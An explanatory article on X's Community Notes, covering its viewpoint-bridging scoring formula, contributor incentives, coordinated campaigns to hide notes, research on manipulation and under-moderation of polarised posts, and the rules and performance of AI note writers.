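People can join as contributors if they have used X for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have not recently broken its rules. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can propose a note, which is a short correction or explanation with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows the note under the post only if raters on different sides support it. If raters on different sides agree that it is bad, it gets the status Not Helpful. All other notes stay at Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see them. Meta and TikTok have introduced similar systems.

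In the pilot, which began in 2021, X chose the notes with the most Helpful votes, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). Contributors tended to support notes by their political allies and to call their opponents' posts misleading. X therefore replaced the vote count with a scoring method that its engineers described in *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name.

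### How the scoring discounts one-sided votes

The software counts a Helpful rating as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. A viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the software calculates from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Two people who keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite signs. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, the last term is positive, so the software expects a higher rating. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its quality is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community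 Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

Suppose the overall mean is 0.17, close to the software's estimate from X's real data. All raters have a leniency of zero, and their viewpoints are either 1 or −1. Five raters on the positive side call a note Helpful, and five on the negative side call it Not Helpful. If q is the note's quality and v its viewpoint, the best fit satisfies 0.17 + q + v = 1 and 0.17 + q − v = 0. This gives v = 0.5 and q = 0.33, which is too low for X to show the note.

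If 20 more people on the positive side had voted Helpful, the two equations would stay the same, and so would the quality. But if two of the five opponents had voted Helpful, the average rating on their side would be 0.4 instead of 0, and the quality would be 0.53.

| Helpful votes, positive side | Helpful votes, negative side | Share of all votes | Note quality | Note viewpoint | Does X show it? |
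|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| 25 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 25 of 25 | No votes | 100% | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |

In the last row, many combinations of quality and viewpoint would fit the ratings equally well. The software penalises large values of both, but quality five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. The numbers in the other rows are calculated without this penalty, which would lower them slightly. The real software also estimates the raters' leniency and viewpoints at the same time as the notes' scores.

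The formula makes it hard for one side to promote a note, but it also gives each side a near-veto. If 15 more opponents called the third note Not Helpful, its quality would fall to 0.38 and X would hide it. More Helpful votes from the positive side couldn't bring it back, because everyone there already supports it. A patient attacker could also open accounts, vote with the other side for a while, and then use those accounts to make a one-sided note look broadly supported.

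### What contributors earn

The formula gives less weight to one-sided pressure, but it does not reward anyone for correcting that pressure. X does not pay contributors. They start as raters and earn the right to write notes when their "Rating Impact" reaches 5. According to a Twitter statement quoted by Social Media Today, this score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the eventual status. It falls when the rating does not match.

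Successful writers can become "top writers", who can see which posts users want notes on and whose notes get priority in X's notifications to raters. Only 3.5% of the people writing notes in June 2026 had this status, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system.

An attack on a note does not raise any of these rewards. When a group votes down an accurate note, someone who rates it Helpful earns no more than for rating any other note, and loses standing if the group succeeds. The same ratings that the group is trying to distort determine who is judged right, much as in UMA's votes on Polymarket disputes. The software ignores raters who match the final result less than two-thirds of the time, so attackers can lose influence if they fail, but nobody else gains what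 they lose.

Some contributors have their own reasons to correct false posts. Indicator, a publication on online deception, found that the contributor who was at one point the most active was linked to Web3 Antivirus, a security company that automatically wrote notes on cryptocurrency scams. Such a company presumably looks for scams anyway, so writing a note takes little extra work.

Political rivalry also motivates people to flag posts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research by Martel and colleagues in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality. More false posts from one party may therefore attract more correction from its opponents. But the same motives also give people a reason to vote down accurate notes on their own side's posts.

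### Attempts to hide notes

During the UK's 2024 general election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives, according to an analysis by Indicator. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they wanted to protect and added their own notes arguing that the posts needed no correction. An unusually high share of the notes on 84 posts lost their Helpful status.

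Five votes can matter because a note needs only about ten ratings to become Helpful. But election posts are contentious, so some of these notes would probably have lost their status anyway. Indicator could not determine who ran the accounts. It found that their objections were sometimes correct and that some of their attempts failed.

Other groups have organised votes in public. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had gained Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

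Truong and colleagues studied attacks on Community Notes by running X's own software on simulated ratings. Attackers who made up between 5% and 20% of the simulated raters could hide nearly all the good notes with a particular slant while leaving other notes almost unaffected. Fewer attackers were enough when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. The rule that excludes unreliable raters worked while attackers were rare, but too many attackers shifted the results so far that their own ratings no longer looked unreliable. Even without attackers, a large share of good notes never appeared.

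These percentages are a poor guide to how many people a real attack would need. X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be 58,000 people. But the simulation spread attackers' ratings over many notes, whereas a real group can concentrate on the few it cares about.

In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the Community Notes software on real ratings after removing the ten most active raters. Of 152,565 Helpful notes, 4,587 lost that status, or about 3%. The most active raters also tended to be the most politically one-sided. The ten were not necessarily manipulators, and in practice other people might have rated the notes in their absence. Still, the result shows that the Helpful status of many notes depends on a handful of votes.

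An attack could also help a note by drawing attention to it. A study by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that posts were more likely to end up with a published note if someone had written that no note was needed. Members of the British group wrote many such notes. But widely read posts probably attract both corrections and objections, so the objections may not have caused the corrections to appear. Unlike Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with comments on a news site, none of these studies assigned attacks at random, so they cannot show how often an attack backfires.

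### Accurate notes that never appear

A note can also fail without any organised attack, because the two sides disagree about the facts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes together with data on political views in 13 countries, and reached the conclusion given in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

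In one example, from the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that none were for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. One post had 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes to correct the claim, but none of the notes won enough agreement, as DiResta (2026) describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

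Before the US midterm elections in November, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the elections. It found that 93.1% had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Thirteen had one, which implies a sample of about 188. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew to be false, so the figure may not hold for all misleading posts on X. It also does not show how many of the posts had an accurate note that raters failed to approve and how many had no note.

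Even successful notes take 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to research by Renault and colleagues cited by Mohammadi and colleagues.

X has a good argument for being this cautious, since a system that published every popular note would let the larger side attach its opinions to its opponents' posts. The notes that pass X's test have a good record. Miller and colleagues cite two studies: Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. X also publishes the ratings and the scoring software, which allowed outsiders to test the system's weaknesses.

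### AI note writers

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems propose notes, while leaving the ratings to people. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for X, had argued for this division of work in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They expected it to produce notes faster while leaving the decision to human raters.

Anyone can enter an AI writer, but it must first pass three tests based on its latest 50 notes:

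- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse.
- A model that predicts whether raters will like a note must give enough of them good scores.

Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote.

Once an AI writer is admitted, its daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that reached Helpful status minus the number that reached Not Helpful status, with the result divided by its total number of notes. When the hit rate is calculated over the last 14 days, it excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

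| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

New writers start with a limit of ten notes a day. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit falls to two a day.

The quota rewards successful correction more directly than anything human contributors earn, because a writer that does well can reach many more readers. But the reward depends on agreement between raters, which is easier to get on some subjects than others. Suppose a writer has a hit rate of 20% on scams and 2% on elections. If it writes only about scams, it can submit 500 notes a day, and about 100 will become Helpful. If it splits its notes equally between the two subjects, its hit rate falls to 11% and its limit to 80 notes a day, of which about nine will become Helpful. A writer that wants readers should therefore avoid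 elections, even if all its election notes are accurate.

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses a model to predict which posts will get a Helpful note, and skips most of the others in the largest feed. It also deletes its notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but a few hostile early ratings might be enough to remove a good note.

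#### How AI notes perform

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) compares AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Purnell wrote it for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share that X displayed, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |

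These figures show that raters accepted AI notes more often, but they don't show that AI notes were better corrections of the same posts. AI writers get lists of posts on which users have asked for help, and quotas limit the weaker AI writers. Human contributors can write about any post, including those few people will see.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no notes proposed by people, so many of them might have gone uncorrected without AI writers. Another 30% had none proposed by AI, which suggests that people still found errors that AI writers missed or avoided.

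#### X as the main writer

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote just over half of the notes X displayed. Indicator described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. After Miller and colleagues published their paper and the code, it became clear that X itself ran most of the dominant accounts. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), an article written with Indicator's editors, found that six accounts run by X had produced more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all Helpful notes.

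X built Community Notes to avoid having to decide which posts were misleading. X now writes most of the corrections, although human raters still decide which ones appear. Outside writers could in principle compete. Miller and colleagues state that the Community Writer follows the same admission rules and quotas as everyone else and receives its posts through the same public interface.

But competing is expensive. DiResta calculated that X's accounts drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 Helpful ones. X can use its own AI models and search its own posts for evidence, while outsiders have to pay for both. About 9% of X's notes became Helpful, counting those it deleted, which was similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and below that of some of the most prolific human writers.

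In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), DiResta explains that many election offices block automated visitors, so her AI note writer often has to wait for a journalist to publish what officials have already announced. Even accurate, neutrally worded notes don't always win enough agreement to appear.

Using more AI writers would not solve that problem. In October, 88% of all notes still had the status "Needs More Ratings", a share that had hardly changed in three years. Some had too few ratings, and others had plenty from only one side.
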